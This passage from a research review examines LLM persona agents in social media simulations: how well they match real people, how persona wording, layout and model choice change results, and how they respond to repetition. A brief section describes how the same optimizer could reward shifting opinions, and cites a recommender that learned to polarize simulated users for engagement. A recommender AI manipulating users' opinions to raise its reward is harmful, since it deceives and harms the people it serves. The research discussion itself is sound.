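The clearest evidence from human participants comes from chat assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then asked 283 people to compare them. The assistant trained with an LLM that was only prompted to play a user earned more reward in training, but people preferred it to the original just 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages 58% of the time. This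 supports Huang and colleagues' decision to fine-tune their agents, though it doesn't show that their training worked. Chat assistants also differ from recommenders in that they deal with one person at a time, while a recommender's mistakes can spread through a network.

### What an independent test would need

An easy first step would be to freeze the PolicySim policy so it stops learning, then run it with new agents based on a different LLM and different data. Suh and colleagues found that this kind of swap exposed the same weakness as their study with people. *MIMESIS* (2026) recommends judging simulators partly by such transfer, and reports that agents trained with its simulator did better with nine unfamiliar user models than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. Passing this test would still not be enough, because different LLMs can share the same faults.

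Real A/B tests provide a harder check. Hut and Masoero simulated 67 past marketing experiments, using agents based on customers who had taken part. The predicted effects were much too large. The agents got the direction right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting an improvement. The real results were also so noisy that repeating an experiment would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the agents can predict which version will win. In 16 of the experiments, they also adjusted the agents to match customers' earlier behaviour, which made the predicted sizes far more accurate.

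In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) found the opposite error. In data from experiments by the website Upworthy, the raw LLM responses showed only 39% of the effect seen in people, and a correction learned from human data closed the gap. Since agents overreacted in one setting and underreacted in another, no single correction factor will work everywhere. Persson and colleagues show that a correction is valid only if the simulated response captures everything about how the change affects people, and if its relationship to human behaviour stays the same in the new test. Past experiments can support these assumptions, but researchers can't confirm them without human results when the change is of a new kind, as a policy discovered by an optimizer is likely to be.

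A convincing trial of PolicySim's policy would need real users. Researchers could fix the policy in advance, then randomly assign online communities to that policy, the epsilon-greedy policy or an ordinary feed. Assigning whole communities would let people respond to one another under the same policy. They should also measure outcomes independently of the reward, for example by having people rate hostility and surveying users about their opinions. Otherwise, the policy could look successful because it selected posts that the automatic toxicity score misjudges.

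### Misuse of the same method

The bandit algorithm optimizes for whatever reward its operator chooses. Huang and colleagues reward polite contact between opponents, but an operator could instead reward shifts in opinion towards a party, a product or a government's position. Huang and colleagues did not do this, and the possibility is inferred from how the method works.

US Special Operations Command is interested in a related use, testing influence campaigns on simulated populations. A document reported by The Intercept (2025) lists "comprehensive models of entire societies" among the technology the command hopes to buy within five to seven years. The list doesn't show that anyone has built or used such a system.

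An optimizer might also change opinions without anyone intending it. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) rewarded a recommender only for engagement and tested it on simple simulated users. It consistently learned to polarize them early, because their later choices were then easier to predict and satisfy. The researchers had built these users so that recommendations could change their opinions. The experiment therefore shows what an engagement reward can encourage, but it doesn't measure how often this happens on real platforms.

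The weaknesses of simulated users also limit their value for manipulation. A policy that changes the opinions of LLM agents may have little effect on people, and Chuang and colleagues' agents tended to change their answers even without talking to anyone. A platform's owner could optimize for opinion change more accurately by experimenting on its real users. Simulation could still make early attempts cheaper and harder for outsiders to notice. Regulators or auditors could ask a platform what its recommender is rewarded for, and check how the recommender affects outcomes that the reward leaves out, such as users' average opinion.

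## How closely persona agents match real people

An agent can write convincing posts and still behave quite differently from the person its persona describes. Most researchers have not checked for this directly. Larooij and Törnberg found that 12 of the 35 studies in their review relied mainly on judgements of plausibility, 14 on resemblance to a familiar social pattern, and 12 on comparison with data from people. (The numbers add up to more than 35 because some studies relied on more than one method.)

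### Plausibility, familiar patterns and human data

Experts, paid online workers or other LLMs judge how plausible the agents are. Park and colleagues used 100 human judges for Smallville. Human judges can notice when an agent contradicts its own description, but untrained people are poor at telling machine text from human text, so their approval is weak evidence. LLM judges are cheaper and probably worse. Larooij and Törnberg object that using an LLM to assess LLM output is circular, and that LLM judges tend to favour their own writing.

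A familiar pattern can be too easy to reproduce to be good evidence that agents resemble people. One study in the review checked for the "friendship paradox", which is that most people have fewer friends than their friends have on average. Suppose three people each have one friend, the same fourth person. That friend has three friends, so the paradox holds for three of the four people. Almost any network with a few very popular members will show something similar, whether or not its members behave like people.

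Comparing agents with human data is a better test if researchers compare the right behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg propose that a check should, at minimum, concern the mechanism or outcome under study, use evidence from people, and produce results that hold across several runs.

### Agents based on two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough comparison of agents with individual people. The team, which includes several of the Smallville researchers, recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life, work, family and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated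 everything except the interview.

People are not perfectly consistent when they take the same survey twice. Participants gave the same answer to a question both times in 79.5% of cases. An agent that matched a person as well as that person matched themselves would therefore score 79.5%, not 100%.

The researchers gave an LLM different kinds of information about each participant and asked it to answer as that person would. The 2026 revision of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

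| Source of the answer | Agreement with the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Agent with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Agent with answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

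Agents given only demographic details did about one percentage point better than guessing the most popular answer for everyone. Agents given the interview closed 47% of the gap between that result and people's consistency in their own answers, and agents given both the interview and survey answers closed 65%. The personas that Törnberg and colleagues built from election surveys fall somewhere in between, since they combine demographic details with ratings of parties and politicians.

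The agents could not look up most of the answers in the interview transcripts. The researchers removed 27 questions that overlapped with the interview. Participants had directly stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining 150, and had said enough for a reasonable guess on about four in ten. Much shorter interviews may be nearly as useful, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

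The two-hour interviews helped the LLM predict what people said they believed, but not how they played economic games. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. With every choice put on a scale from 0 to 1, agents given demographic details missed the person's real choice by 0.27 on average, and agents given the interview and survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, while people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

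### Surveys and scrolling

Using a feed is more like playing those games than answering the survey, because users are acting rather than describing themselves. A survey also requires an answer to every question, whereas most posts in a feed get no reaction. If someone reacts to two posts in every hundred, an agent that ignored every post would predict 98% of that person's decisions correctly, but on a platform full of such agents, no post would get a reaction.

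Surveys may also record where people stand on an issue without recording how much they care, as *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* points out. How much they care matters most for how active they are. Of two people who favour stricter gun laws, one may post about them every day and the other never. If both personas contain only the line "You support stricter gun laws", the LLM cannot tell them apart.

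### Predicting real replies

A more direct test is to hide something a user wrote and ask an LLM to predict it. Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, using English and German replies on X and Luxembourgish comments on a news site. They tested three small open models on 650 users per language. The models received nothing about the user, a written profile, up to 29 of the user's earlier replies with the posts that prompted them, or both the profile and the replies. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the replies of 3,800 other users and repeated the test.

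They measured how far the predicted reply was from the real one in meaning, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the maximum distance. They also compared the lengths. These are the English results for Llama 3.1:

| Information about the user | Distance before fine-tuning | Length before fine-tuning (real = 1) | Distance after fine-tuning | Length after fine-tuning (real = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
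| None | 0.615 | 4.4 | 0.418 | 1.0 |
| Written profile | 0.513 | 4.9 | 0.407 | 0.9 |
| Earlier replies | 0.428 | 1.1 | 0.399 | 1.1 |
| Both | 0.420 | 1.1 | 0.397 | 1.0 |

Most social media simulations rely on a written profile and an LLM without fine-tuning. In this test, that combination produced replies almost five times too long, even though the profiles were better than most because a much larger LLM had written each one after reading the user's comments. The user's earlier replies worked better than the profile, and adding the profile to them helped very little.

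After fine-tuning, the model did as well with no information about the user (a distance of 0.418) as the original model did with a profile and earlier replies (0.420). Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people reply on X in general. Giving the fine-tuned model information about the individual reduced the distance only to 0.397.

An average distance can also hide mistakes that would matter a lot in a study of hostility. For example, when someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user laughed and sympathized, but the fine-tuned model generated a reply telling the poster to be grateful for having a job.

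In German, fine-tuning made the wording of the generated comments more realistic but barely changed their distance in meaning from real ones. In Luxembourgish, it corrected their length, but the distance grew from 0.579 to 0.605, so the model had learned the form of comments but not what people would say. Larger models might do better.

Two features of the design make the results hard to apply to feeds. First, people could have written many different replies to the same post, and without a repeat like the one in the interview study, nobody knows how low the distance could reasonably go. Second, every test case is a reply that somebody chose to write, so a model could do very well at this task and still fail to predict which posts a user would scroll past.

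### Politeness and anger

LLM text is usually wordier and more polite than human text, and Larooij and Törnberg note that computer analysis can detect differences that human readers miss. In a 2025 study, Nicolò Pagan and colleagues had nine open models reply to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their classifiers distinguished the models' replies from people's roughly 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Emotional tone was among the most persistent differences, even after the researchers tried to make the models more human-like. The models' replies also had lower toxicity scores on all three platforms.

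Engagement ranking can only amplify anger that somebody has expressed, so a simulation with too few angry replies could understate the harm of this ranking. A comparison between feeds might still be sound if agents were too polite by the same amount under every feed.

### Long feeds, norms and popular posts

Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, tested whether agents respond to their surroundings in the ways that theories about people predict, but did not compare agents with individuals. Their 558 agents had the profiles of real users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, who had discussed the AI company DeepSeek. During a simulated day, agents saw 7, 10, 18 or 33 posts at a time, along with each post's likes and reposts. The prompt told agents that most people liked posts, that most people reposted them, or nothing about what other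 users usually did.

The agents read most posts without reacting, between 73% and 98% depending on the condition. In the basic condition, the odds that an agent would react to a post nobody had reacted to yet were 73% lower in the longest feed than in the shortest. This fits the theory that people become more selective when they have too much to read. Agents also reacted more to popular posts. Reposts made up less than 2% of reactions when the prompt included nothing about other users, but between 62% and 83% when reposting was described as normal. When the prompt gave the share of likes as about 80% of reactions, the actual share was 93% or more, so the agents weren't simply copying the numbers they were given.

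These results are encouraging, but each has another possible explanation. An agent that liked exactly one post per visit would react to 14% of a 7-post feed and 3% of a 33-post feed, even if it was not overloaded. Popularity was not randomly assigned, so an interesting post could attract reactions both early and late even if no agent looked at the counts. An experiment that gave random posts a few extra likes would separate the effect of the counts from the effect of the posts' appeal. The effect of norms is clearly causal because the researchers changed the prompt themselves. But the theory predicts only that people will move towards what others do, not whether one passage of text should raise the share of reposts from 2% to more than 60%, and the study has no human group for comparison.

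### Too little variety and too much partisanship

Errors in individual agents would matter less if they cancelled out across a large group, but many of them go in the same direction. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review by Wu and colleagues of studies that measured how much agents' behaviour varied. Most of those studies found less variation among agents than among people. The interview study shows several related problems:

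| Measure | Agents with demographic details | Agents with interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of survey answers (people = 1) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |
| Typical size of experimental effects (people = 1) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

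A correlation of 0.57 means that ideology accounts for about a third of the variation in an attitude, compared with about 7% for a correlation of 0.26. Knowing only that a demographic agent is conservative is therefore enough to guess many of its views on other issues, while real conservatives are harder to predict. This could distort a test of bridging ranking, because a simulation with too few Republicans who support abortion rights, or Democrats who own guns, will probably contain too few posts that appeal to both sides.

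Early studies found that LLM personas exaggerated partisanship. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had an LLM play respondents to the American National Election Study and rate how warmly they felt towards political groups. The average ratings looked realistic, but the simulated members of particular groups were more partisan than the real ones. In 2025, Serina Chang and colleagues asked LLMs to connect people drawn from US census data into a social network. The models greatly overestimated political homophily, the tendency to connect with people who share one's politics, and party mattered more in their networks than gender, age, race or religion.

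The simulated platform in Larooij and Törnberg's study of six reforms had the same tendency, with only 8% of ties crossing party lines. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* cites a study of about 4,000 US legislators on Twitter, where 21.5% of ties crossed party lines. Legislators are not typical users, but they are, if anything, likely to be more partisan.

### Whether newer models are better

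Newer models are more accurate but not always more varied. Park and colleagues originally ran their agents on GPT-4o. Switching to Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy on the survey by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for every kind of agent.

Switching from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 also made the agents fairer to conservatives. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, reports that AI estimates of public opinion have tended to represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones. With GPT-4o, demographic agents gave the right answer 63% of the time for extremely liberal participants and 49% for conservative ones. With Opus 5.5, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups fell from 14 points to 8. It fell to 5.2 points when the agents also had the interview and survey answers, the same as the gap in how consistently the groups themselves answered from one week to the other.

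But the newer model, Opus 5.5, reduced variety. Demographic agents had 94% of the real spread of answers with GPT-4o and 70% with Opus 5.5. The newer model also exaggerated experimental effects more. Among agents with interviews, the typical effect was 3.3 times the human size with GPT-4o and 5.2 times with Opus 5.5.

Higher accuracy can reduce variety. Suppose 70% of people with a certain persona support a policy. An LLM that always answers "support" is right 70% of the time, but its simulated group is unanimous. An LLM that answers "support" at random 70% of the time produces the correct split, but it is right about each person only 58% of the time. The first LLM scores higher when agents are graded one by one, but a simulated platform needs something closer to the second. This may be part of the explanation here, since Opus 5.5 agents repeated their own answers far more consistently than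 people did.

There is less evidence about homophily. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* used four models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and still reports almost complete segregation by party when agents had their full personas. However, the wording of the personas made a large difference.

### Realistic groups of unrealistic individuals

Agents can also roughly reproduce a group's behaviour for the wrong reasons. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents repeat a large human experiment on cooperation. Players were connected in a network and chose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the other player nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. After each round, players saw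 what their neighbours had done and earned.

Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation. For their main analysis, the researchers used the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4. As in the human experiment, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and it reached similar levels on a regular grid and on an uneven network where some players had many more neighbours than others. However, agents on the grid cooperated 29% of the time, compared with 37% for people. The match is also weaker evidence that agents behave like people because the researchers had picked this model for its fit to the human average.

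Individual agents were less realistic. On the grid, cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. On the uneven network, the figures were much closer, at 16 and 15. Agents on the grid also made decisions differently from people. After defecting, they responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite direction from people who had just defected. After cooperating, their chance of cooperating again differed from people's by 39 points on average.

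Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random made the rises and falls in cooperation on the grid look more human. It also reduced the 39-point error, but only to 25 points. Adding noise can therefore make a simulation's overall results more realistic even while most of its agents still follow the wrong rules.

Agents can match real users' average behavior under one policy and still mispredict the effect of another if they respond to the feed by different rules. Suppose a real user replies politely with probability 0.2 + 0.5x, where x is the share of polite posts in the feed, and an agent does so with probability 0.6 - 0.3x. If half the posts are polite, both reply politely 45% of the time, so the simulation matches the real average. Now suppose a new ranking policy raises the share of polite posts to 80%. Real users would reply politely 60% of the time, but agents would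 do so only 36% of the time. The simulation would wrongly show the new policy making conversations less polite, and more data on the average under the old feed would not reveal the error.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues similarly argue that matching people at the group level may be enough to forecast a limited outcome under nearly the same conditions, but that predicting how people respond to an intervention also requires realistic individual differences and decision rules. For a feed experiment, researchers could start by showing people and agents the same posts in several mixtures and comparing how their reactions change.

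### The case for simulation

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, a 2025 position paper by Jacy Anthis and colleagues, treats these failures as solvable. It lists five: too little diversity, bias in the portrayal of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like results from processes unlike human ones, and poor performance in unfamiliar situations. Its proposed remedies include prompts with much more context and fine-tuning on social science data. It argues that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that wider use may soon follow.

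The interview study offers good support for both remedies, at least on surveys. Adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt closed about half of the typical gap between demographic agents and people across eight kinds of distortion. When Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model on other participants' data, this rose to 69%, and accuracy reached 75.2%. Fine-tuning with only demographic details brought accuracy to just 62.2%, so the rich information was essential. (The two papers share an author, Michael Bernstein, who has since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour with two other authors of the interview study.)

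The remedies did not work for the economic games, where the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer. They are also harder to apply to a social network. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 each for the interview and first round of tests, so 500 agents would cost $30,000, not including any data on likes or replies. Real posting histories are cheaper, but Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their data never explicitly agreed to let a model imitate them. A feed that nobody has built is also an unfamiliar situation, with no human reactions for a model to learn from.

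Pilot studies are a more realistic use for now. Participants in the interview study also took part in five social science experiments, and the best-informed agents predicted fairly well which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92. Five experiments are very few, but agents with this ability could help a researcher choose which of ten feed designs to try on people first. They would be a poor guide to how many people to recruit. The number of participants needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a researcher who overestimated an effect by a factor of 4.9 would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

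## How results change with persona wording, model and settings

The partisan camps on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform depend heavily on a few sentences in the agents' personas. Dimitris Michailidis, Petter Törnberg and Fernando Santos showed this in October 2026, in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, by deleting some of those sentences and rerunning the simulation. Other researchers have changed a persona's layout, the underlying model, or settings such as feed length. Several of these changes also altered the results, sometimes in opposite directions for different models.

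### Deleting the partisan sentences

The full persona describes an agent's politics in several overlapping ways, including the people and groups it loves or hates, its party identity ("You are a strong Democrat") and its 2020 vote. The loves and hates come from the election survey's thermometer questions. A rating of 90 degrees or more produces a sentence beginning "You love", and a rating of 10 or less produces one beginning "You hate". An agent based on a respondent who rates Donald Trump at 10 therefore hates him, but would have no stated feelings about him if the rating were 11.

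The researchers removed the loves and hates from the personas, then the party identity, and finally the vote. Even the shortest version kept the agent's ideology (such as "slightly liberal"), the national problems it considered most important, its demographic details and its hobbies. The feed, the available actions and the news stories stayed the same. Most runs had 500 agents and lasted 5,000 steps, with ten random seeds for each setting. Runs with GPT-5.4 mini, one of the four models, had only 200 agents and 2,000 steps because the model was expensive. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, and the researchers report that the other models gave consistent results.

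Before the agents interacted, each one answered a questionnaire in which it rated both parties on the thermometer, judged whether the parties' members were honest, selfish and so on, and chose which kinds of people it would follow.

| Sentences removed | Gap in warmth between the parties | Character judgements and choices of whom to follow | Cross-party ties on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 15 degrees wider than in the survey | Almost total preference for own party | Almost none |
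| Loves and hates | Close to the survey | Little or no change | Little or no change |
| Loves, hates and party | Narrower than in the survey | Weaker preference for own party | Large increase, with Republican agents near a real benchmark |
| Loves, hates, party and vote | Narrower than in the survey | Weaker preference, especially among Democratic agents | Democratic agents near the benchmark too |

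The agents were therefore more hostile than the survey respondents before they read any posts. With full personas, all the Democratic agents described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. Deleting the thermometer sentences corrected the thermometer ratings but did not change these judgements, which softened only when the party sentence was also deleted.

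On the platform, removing the loves, hates and party identity together produced the largest change. The feed in the main runs already gave extra visibility to posts from the other party, but agents with full personas followed almost no one from it. With the shorter personas, the share of cross-party ties approached the 21.5% found among US legislators on Twitter. A network with that share has an E–I index of -0.57, compared with nearly -1 for the full personas. The most effective of the six reforms in the 2025 study raised the index by only 0.10. Which survey answers the personas included seems to have mattered several times as much as the choice of feed, although the comparison is rough because the newer runs were shorter.

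Strong partisans also lost some of their advantage in reposts when the partisan sentences disappeared. The baseline platform had three problems, and at least two of them depend partly on the personas. (The study did not measure inequality of attention.)

Each agent also has a public biography of up to 140 characters, which other agents see when deciding whether to follow that agent. Removing partisan statements only from the biographies had little effect, which fits the earlier finding that hiding biographies barely changed the network. Agents are still told how to feel about their opponents, even when the opponents' profiles are less partisan.

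### No version matches every benchmark

Besides the legislators' network, the researchers used a study of 2.2 million political tweets from the 2012 US election. The study classified users by the politicians they followed and found cross-party follow rates of 33% for liberals and 20% for conservatives.

People who follow politicians, like the legislators themselves, are probably more partisan than ordinary users. Legislators also have professional reasons to follow or avoid one another, and the data come from an election campaign and the COVID-19 pandemic, which were unusual periods. If ordinary users mix more than these groups do, an agent network that matches the benchmarks is too divided to represent them.

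No persona matched all the evidence. The version without loves and hates had about the right gap in warmth but almost no cross-party ties, while the versions with more realistic ties had too small a gap. With all three kinds of sentence removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said in the questionnaire that they would follow someone from the other party. The Republican figure is close to the observed 20%, but the Democratic figure is well above the observed 33%.

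Even the difference between the parties is hard to interpret. It resembles the 2012 data, in which conservatives followed opponents less often than liberals did. But a 2021 Twitter experiment by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues found that both parties preferred their own side about equally when forming ties, so the agents could have reproduced that difference for the wrong reason.

A researcher who had seen only the cross-party ties might have picked one of the shorter personas and called the simulation realistic. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* warns against using the deletions to choose a persona, because they measure how much a conclusion depends on the persona and can't identify the correct one.

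### Positions without importance

The researchers suggest that the problem arises because surveys record people's positions but not how much they care about them. In a persona, even an opinion the respondent rarely thinks about becomes an instruction that applies to every decision the agent makes, including whether to repost a story about baseball. Since LLMs tend to produce text that fits their prompt, each political sentence in the persona can make the agent focus more on politics.

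Adding a sentence saying that the agent cares little about politics might not solve this. The researchers note that even "You never talk about politics" could draw the model's attention to the subject, just as telling someone not to think of a white bear makes them think of one. They suggest that interviews might be better source material because people mostly mention what matters to them.

A further experiment tested whether adding other interests would reduce political division. Half the agents were given "You love soccer" and the other half "You hate soccer". Political division stayed the same with every version of the persona. As political sentences were removed from the personas, agents sorted themselves more by their feelings about soccer, although the increase was uneven and soon levelled off. Soccer never divided them as much as politics had.

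The soccer sentence had more influence when it competed with fewer political sentences, which gives the explanation some support. But it can't be the whole explanation, because "You love soccer" is worded as strongly as "You love Joe Biden" and is just as permanent. The model may also have learned from human writing that people choose their company by party more than by sport. A more direct test would use a survey that asks how much each issue matters, then compare personas that include only the important issues with personas that include them all.

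### Would the reforms rank in the same order?

A change in the baseline does not by itself overturn a comparison between feeds. The best feed would still be the best if shorter personas raised cross-party ties equally under every feed, but there is good reason to doubt that they would.

Suppose an agent sees 100 authors from its own party and 20 from the other, and follows half of those from its own. If it follows 1% of the authors from the other party, they make up about 0.4% of the accounts it follows, and a feed that shows it three times as many of them raises this share to only 1.2%. If it follows 25% of them, the same feed raises the share from 9% to 23%. The weak effects of the 2025 reforms could therefore come partly from personas that made agents refuse almost all contact with the other party.

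Existing tests don't settle whether bridging would still increase cross-party ties the most, or chronological order would still increase equality the most, if the agents were less partisan. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their baseline with a Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 and found the same broad patterns, but they did not rerun the six reforms with either model. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* used only two feeds, one chronological and one that boosted the other party.

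### One persona in three layouts

Deleting a sentence removes information, so some change in behaviour is reasonable. Ye and colleagues tried to keep the information and change only its layout. Their first test was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma rather than a social media simulation. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

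The persona describes a strategic player who wants to maximize its long-term payoff. It appears as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. In the results published in May 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. With DeepSeek V3.2, the difference was about 1 point. In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reported very similar figures:

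| Underlying model | Change in cooperation, list instead of paragraph | Change in cooperation, table instead of paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | -75 points | -1 point |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | -78 points | -14 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | -36 points | -36 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | -1 point | -8 points |

The three versions also differ slightly in wording. The list has a separate line with an instruction to stay strategic and competitive, while the paragraph mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence. This could explain some of the drop in cooperation. But the table contains the same line as the list, and GPT-5.2 agents with the table cooperated almost as often as those with the paragraph. So layout itself seems to affect cooperation, at least for GPT-5.2.

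Testing only single agents would have been misleading about how pairs behave. Against a programmed opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. That is the largest difference the game allows (5 points instead of 3), so the table agents must have exploited this opponent in virtually every round. Yet they cooperated about 97% of the time when they played each other. The prompt may explain part of the contrast, because it told agents playing each other that the other player was a model with the same kind of prompt. Either way, a layout can make a large difference to a single agent and almost none to a pair. Switching from the paragraph to the list had a larger effect in pairs, where it changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points, compared with an average of 27 against programmed opponents.

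The 76-point shift doesn't show how much layout matters on a simulated platform, because an agent reading a feed has more options than these players and no explicit payoff.

### Layout and settings on a platform

Ye and colleagues ran a separate simulation for that purpose, in which 100 agents discuss whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. The agents' opinions and connections never change, so an echo chamber can form only through whom they choose to repost and reply to. In each of 15 rounds, about 30% of the agents become active and see up to five recent posts from their connections. The main measure is the share of reposts and replies that are between agents with the same stance.

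In the May results with GPT-5.2, lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised this share from 0.542 to 0.568. Neither extending the agents' memory from two rounds to four nor making half the agents active in each round had a significant effect. The October study tested four models and added a comparison of persona layouts. The table gives changes in the same share in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

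| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona as prose instead of a list | -5.1* | +1.0* | -2.3* | +7.2* |
| 50% of agents active instead of 30% | +3.2* | +6.0* | +6.1* | +7.0* |
| Memory of four rounds instead of two | -1.1 | +3.9* | +3.8* | +5.8* |
| Feed of ten posts instead of five | +0.6 | +1.2* | +0.9* | +0.6 |

With GPT-5.2, the effect of a longer feed did not replicate when the same team tested it again. It fell from 2.6 points in May, with 30 runs per condition, to 0.6 in October and was no longer significant, while the effect of activity became significant. The October analysis used a stricter correction for testing several settings at once, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the estimate itself shrank and the May result (p = 0.003) would have stayed significant after a correction for three settings.

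The small effect of feed length may also be specific to this platform. Agents have about eight connections on average. If 30% of them are active in each round and the feed goes back two rounds, an average agent has at most about five recent posts to see, so raising the limit to ten would often add nothing. Making more agents active, or letting the feed go back further, would give agents more posts to see and more chances to find someone who agrees with them. The memory setting probably controls how far back the feed goes, since the prompt contains no other record of past rounds. Feed length could matter much more on a platform with plenty of posts. The results also provide no evidence about ranking, because all the posts come from an agent's own connections.

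Persona layout had the least consistent effect. Switching from a list to prose weakened the echo chamber with GPT-5.2 and Gemini but strengthened it with DeepSeek, so studies using different models could reach opposite conclusions about layout.

Such a change could also go unnoticed. In matched runs with the two layouts, the GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, so the platform would have looked equally busy. But they chose the same person to repost or reply to in only 55% of cases. Some of these differences would probably have arisen by chance in any rerun. However, interactions across groups rose by about 5 points with the prose personas, so the layout also had a systematic effect.

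### Separating the model from the persona

Most of these platforms run every agent on one model, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's success comes from its persona and how much from the model's writing style. Roytburg and Ippolito separated the two by running several models on the same platform and rotating the personas among them. They ran 214 simulations with five open models and counted the comments each agent received per post. The personas came from agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so they don't represent particular people.

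| Models on the platform | Variation in comments per post explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Posts by gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments, and posts by Magistral Small the fewest. In the two- and three-model runs that included gpt-oss-20b, its agents received on average 42% more comments than their proportional share. When the rest of the assignment stayed the same, a persona averaged 11.5 comments per post with gpt-oss-20b and 8.9 with Magistral Small.

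The rise in the model's influence shown in the table, from 10.2% to 31.7%, may be partly due to which models took part, rather than how many. All the four-model runs included both the most and the least popular model, which makes large differences likely. Only one of the ten possible pairs and three of the ten possible trios include both.

Differences in writing seem to explain why some models' posts got more comments than others. A simple text classifier could identify which of the five models had written a post or comment 92% of the time, even though the models were playing many different characters. The persona was harder to identify, but the classifier still got it right 33% of the time, compared with the 2% expected by chance. Once the analysis included the style and length of the posts, knowing which model had written a post added almost nothing to predictions of how many comments it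 would get.

This is a problem for tests of engagement ranking. The feed in this study favoured posts with many comments, so it would have tended to give gpt-oss-20b's posts more space. The model already led in the first quarter of the runs, and its lead did not grow afterwards, so the feed probably did not create it. But if a researcher mixes models to make a simulated population more varied, a ranking rule may appear to favour certain kinds of people when it favours one model's prose. Using a single model avoids this confusion, but then every post has that model's style.

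### Models respond differently to repetition

People tend to rate a claim as more likely to be true if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect). A feed that keeps showing the same popular posts could therefore make false claims more believable. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested whether LLM agents show the same effect.

They prompted each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, with a separate run for each quality. If repetition raised all four ratings, the model might be favouring anything familiar, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. The experiment used 100 statements and produced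 about 336,000 ratings.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | -0.15 | -0.11 | -0.32 |
| GPT-5 nano | -0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | -0.26 | -0.08 |

Only Gemma's ratings clearly resembled the human pattern, with repetition raising ratings for truth more than for anything else. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on everything, especially importance. Llama rated them very slightly truer but lower in other respects, and GPT-5 nano mostly rated them less interesting. If a researcher used these models to test a feed that limits how often a false post can appear, the limit would probably make Gemma and Qwen agents less likely to believe the post, but it probably wouldn't change what GPT-5 nano agents believe.

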